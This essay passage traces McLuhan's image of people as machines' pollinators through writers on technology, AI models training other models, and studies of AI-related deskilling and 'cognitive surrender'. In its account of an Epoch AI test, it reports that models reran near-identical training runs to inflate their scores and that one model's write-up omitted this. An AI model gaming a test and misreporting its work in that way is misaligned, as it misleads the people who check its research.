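Writers on intelligent machines have continued to use the image. The philosopher Manuel De Landa wrote *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) in the persona of a "robot historian", as the introduction to his interview *1000 Years of War* explains. In a passage Erik Davis quotes in his review of the book, Techgnosis' *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a robot studying its own ancestry would regard people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers". De Landa uses the robot to look at military history from an unfamiliar angle, which does not require him to believe that machines have interests.

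Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, does make that stronger claim in *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology* (2008), where he argues that technology as a whole, which he calls the technium, has its own agenda. From technology's point of view, he writes, people are "the mysterious walking-around glands that reproduce them". The website Next Nature, which republished the essay, pointed readers to McLuhan's Playboy interview.

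Kelly's main evidence is a feedback loop in which technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure to consume, which leads to more technology. A servomechanism such as the rudder motor shrinks the error until there is almost nothing left to correct, but each round of Kelly's loop makes the next one bigger. He thinks a system with an agenda of its own would behave like this. One reader joked under the essay that it would make just as much sense about carrots. This is a good objection, because carrots also feed people who then plant more carrots, and that loop runs without the carrots wanting anything.

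In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly answered the objection that technology cannot reproduce alone by noting that more than half of living species are parasites. He also gave human decisions a larger role. Sivers's reading notes on the book, also titled *What Technology Wants*, list three forces that Kelly thinks shape technology: its built-in direction, its history and society's "collective free will".

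The reviewer for American Scientist placed the book in McLuhan's line of argument and complained that such writers prefer generalising to looking closely at any one technology. Two of the review's counterexamples also apply to McLuhan. The Japanese adopted the gun and then gave it up for several centuries, which shows that people can stop reproducing a technology that works. The Incas, the Aztecs and the Mayans never developed the wheel, although they had loads to carry.

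Sivers's notes also give a better argument that users are subordinate to their technology than the bee comparison does. A new technology may start as an option and then change society so much that people have to use it. If the executive threw away his watch, people would still expect him at nine.

### When machines build machines

The comparison assumes that machines need people to multiply, and writers who use it have long expected this to change. Kelly noted that computer chips already helped design other chips, and he thought technology would inevitably reproduce itself one day. McLuhan had made a similar prediction in *The Mechanical Bride*, where he quoted Butler's remark that a stoker is almost a cook for his engine and then envisioned an "unaided factory" that would produce cars as naturally as the liver secretes bile.

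AI development now offers a partial test of McLuhan's idea that machines depend on people to reproduce. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one AI model carrying out the later stage of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. According to the same article, Anthropic said that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its work, but that no AI system had yet designed its successor without human help.

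McLuhan's comparison also has humans helping machines "to evolve ever new forms", as bees do for plants, and this work of invention has proved harder to hand over to machines. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips, without internet access. Each model had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

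GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. The figure fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would raise their scores, and Sol's write-up did not mention this. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all such research carefully. Two newer models still could not match the human method, though they had probably seen it in training.

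The 15% figure may not last long. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in November that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In the Epoch test, though, people still chose the goal, paid for the chips and measured how far the models fell short, which in the ship example means choosing the rudder angle and reading the sensor.

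If machines take over those jobs too, the comparison with bees suggests that people would get less wealth from them. Plants that evolve to pollinate themselves often produce smaller flowers with less nectar, since they no longer depend on insects. But bees don't own flowers, whereas people can get wealth from machines by owning them, as well as by working with them or buying what they make. Whether people would continue to get that wealth depends on who owns and controls the machines.

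## The argument in debates about AI dependence and deskilling

In *I Saw Something New in San Francisco*, a New York Times column of 29 March 2026, Ezra Klein uses McLuhan's chapter to think about AI. He starts with Narcissus at the pool and sees a similar attraction in AI systems, which return a user's half-formed thought in a more polished form. The systems also keep referring to what they have stored about the user, and Klein finds that this constantly reinforces "a certain version of myself".

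Klein borrows a distinction between cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an aid such as a calculator, and cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's judgment as one's own without checking it. He doubts that the two are so distinct, because calculators have "surely atrophied" his own maths and mapping services have worsened his sense of direction. He expects cognitive surrender to erode some abilities and stop people from developing others. He uses the column itself as an example. It began as a vague thought about AI and McLuhan, and he thinks that whatever he gained from writing it came from the toil of redrafting.

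The argument therefore starts by using "amputation" to mean a loss of awareness and ends by using it to mean the decay of an unaided ability. People can suffer either one without the other. Klein has lost some of his sense of direction, but he is aware of the loss and knows why it happened. A writer might keep all her skills and never notice that a chatbot was steering her towards the same few opinions.

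In McLuhan's version of the myth, Narcissus mistakes his own reflection for another person. Cognitive surrender also reverses this mistake, since people who surrender to an AI system take its judgment for their own.

In *Updating McLuhan*, Barrientos-Báez, Barceló-Sánchez and Caldevilla-Domínguez (2026) describe the harm of AI mainly as atrophy. They call AI the ultimate extension of the human mind, but they explain the harm through another of McLuhan's ideas, the law of reversal, which holds that a technology pushed to its limits produces the opposite of what people wanted from it. A tool meant to strengthen thinking could then weaken memory, attention and critical thinking, a condition they call "cognitive sedentarism". Reversal supports the atrophy reading better than the Narcissus chapter does, because it applies only to overuse, whereas McLuhan's numbness comes with any use at all. They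 discuss numbness mainly in a passage on artists, who they think can stand outside a new medium while everyone else stops noticing it.

Their evidence is weaker than their choice of theory. They support "digital amnesia" by citing the "Google effect", the idea that people remember how to find information instead of the information itself. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that parts of the original 2011 result have repeatedly failed to replicate.

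*Consciousness à la Marshall McLuhan* (2026), an article in American Behavioral Scientist, relates McLuhan's idea of extension to AI's impact on human consciousness, which has more to do with awareness than with skill.

Researchers have begun to measure both kinds of loss, though nobody designed the studies that follow to test McLuhan.

### Colonoscopists working without AI

The most discussed evidence of lost ability comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found one in 28.4% of 795 examinations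 in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as the heavier workload, could have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped show whether the doctors were hurrying.

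Two other results are hard to explain as a loss of skill. Doctors found just as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, as critics of the study have also noted. And with AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. That difference could be due to chance, but if doctors had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the AI-assisted rate to be higher. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from exposure to it.

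They suspect that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, and don't claim that the doctors had forgotten what an adenoma looks like. This explanation is more plausible than a loss of skill, since three months is a short time to lose what took decades to build. It is also closer to McLuhan's dulled perception than to the atrophy reading, because a doctor whose attention has slackened still has the ability and can use it again when she concentrates.

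*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but after it was removed, their rate was not significantly different from where it started.

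The trial therefore found neither deskilling nor lasting learning. It counted polyps instead of confirmed adenomas, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline. Still, the Polish result now looks much less secure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

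Evidence from aviation better supports the atrophy reading. Margondai and colleagues describe research on pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened mental skills, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

### Following wrong answers

Klein took the term "cognitive surrender" from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven short reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

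In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, so some of those who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake anyway. The change in accuracy is a safer measure. Accuracy rose to 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. This fall of about 14 points shows that access to bad advice made people do worse than they would have alone.

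Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, against 65.3% for those without it. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because their accuracy also rose, to about 51% averaged across the two kinds of question, but their confidence rose roughly twice as much. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

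This last result comes closest to McLuhan's numbness, since people did not seem to feel the difference between good help and bad. But Shaw and Nave measured participants' confidence and did not ask whether they thought the chatbot had changed how they reasoned. Someone can be confidently wrong while fully aware that she is relying on a machine. Relying on it may even be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system can be the best choice when it is better than its user, and most people do not expect a chatbot to have secret instructions to mislead them.

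The third experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the effect is automatic. The researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They still followed most of its mistakes, but a reflex of the nervous system should not weaken so much in response to small incentives and feedback. Participants were also more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

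*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise that their performance had suffered. This is probably the best match for Klein's worry, although the students failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. A version of the assistant that withheld full answers prevented the harm to exam performance.

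### Feedback on how people use AI

Maier and colleagues wanted to prevent such losses without restricting the assistant. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. Four of the five groups practised with an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. Some participants received feedback after each question on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

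| Group | Practice questions on which people requested the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with the points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the two groups that received feedback, participants asked for fewer full answers and scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without feedback. The points scheme had no clear effect on either measure. People who received only the feedback scored close to those who had practised without AI.

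The experiment did not show that feedback prevents deskilling, because it did not establish that using AI alone caused any. The group given only AI scored just three points below the group without AI, a gap that could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues think the assistant's design may explain the small gap, since people had to ask for a full answer and fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. The benefit of feedback was also only narrowly significant.

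The experiment is also a small test of McLuhan's hope that understanding media would give people some control over them. Part of the feedback, called a "process mirror", showed people how they had just used the assistant, so unlike Narcissus they could recognise the behaviour as their own. After requesting one full answer, people who received feedback requested another on the next question 55.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for those who didn't receive it. Yet they became no better at predicting their test scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their habits changed without any measurable gain in self-knowledge, which suggests that a timely reminder may do more good than the deeper understanding McLuhan recommended.

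The experiment lasted a single session, so it cannot show what years of offloading would do. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of such long-term effects in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and "an open empirical question", because existing studies do not show that people remain worse off after the assistance ends.

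### Calculators and notebooks

People have worried about earlier aids too, and the evidence on calculators is reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 79 classroom studies and the other of 54, that both found calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

Klein's complaint about his own maths may still be true. The classroom studies followed pupils who were being taught mathematics while they used calculators, whereas Klein is an adult who has presumably stopped practising. This suggests that an aid does less harm when people keep practising the skill. Margondai and colleagues also cite navigation research consistent with this, in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and declined faster over three years.

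A more radical reply is that tests should measure the person together with the tool, not the person alone. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an object outside the body can be part of someone's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, testing him without it is like testing someone else after removing part of their brain. On this view, a fall in unaided scores need not matter much if the person and the tool do better together and the tool stays available.

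That last condition matters because Otto owns his notebook, but most people do not own their chatbot. Trust is a harder problem. Clark and Chalmers require that the person can reach the aid easily and reliably, and that he automatically accepts what it contains. Otto does not verify what he reads in his notebook. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should not accept a chatbot's output this way, since it is often wrong and still sounds confident, so a careful user consults AI without making it part of his mind. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the participants who accepted wrong answers came closer to meeting the condition of automatic acceptance than those who checked.

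Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept much of the extended-mind view and even argue that designers should treat AI as part of the self. They think writing, numeracy and computers often reorganised mental work without diminishing it. But they see generative AI as different because it also explains, weighs evidence, compares alternatives and recommends what to do, whereas earlier tools usually left people to interpret and check the results. They object to "unstructured delegation" and want AI systems to signal uncertainty, justify their claims and draw on varied sources, so that users still exercise some judgment.

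Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about composition. Older aids took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can compose the thought itself. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. In the best-known study behind it, researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced. Other researchers have since criticised the study's analysis and reporting. The result also does not show that the chatbot users had become worse at writing, because people have little reason to remember sentences they did not compose.

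The reply is more persuasive about learners. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, and a rough estimate will often expose a mistyped number, whereas a pupil who asks a chatbot for an argument may have to decide only the topic. Checking the argument takes much the same skill as writing it, so a pupil who has never learned to build one will find it hard to spot a bad one. The calculator studies give little reason to dismiss this worry.
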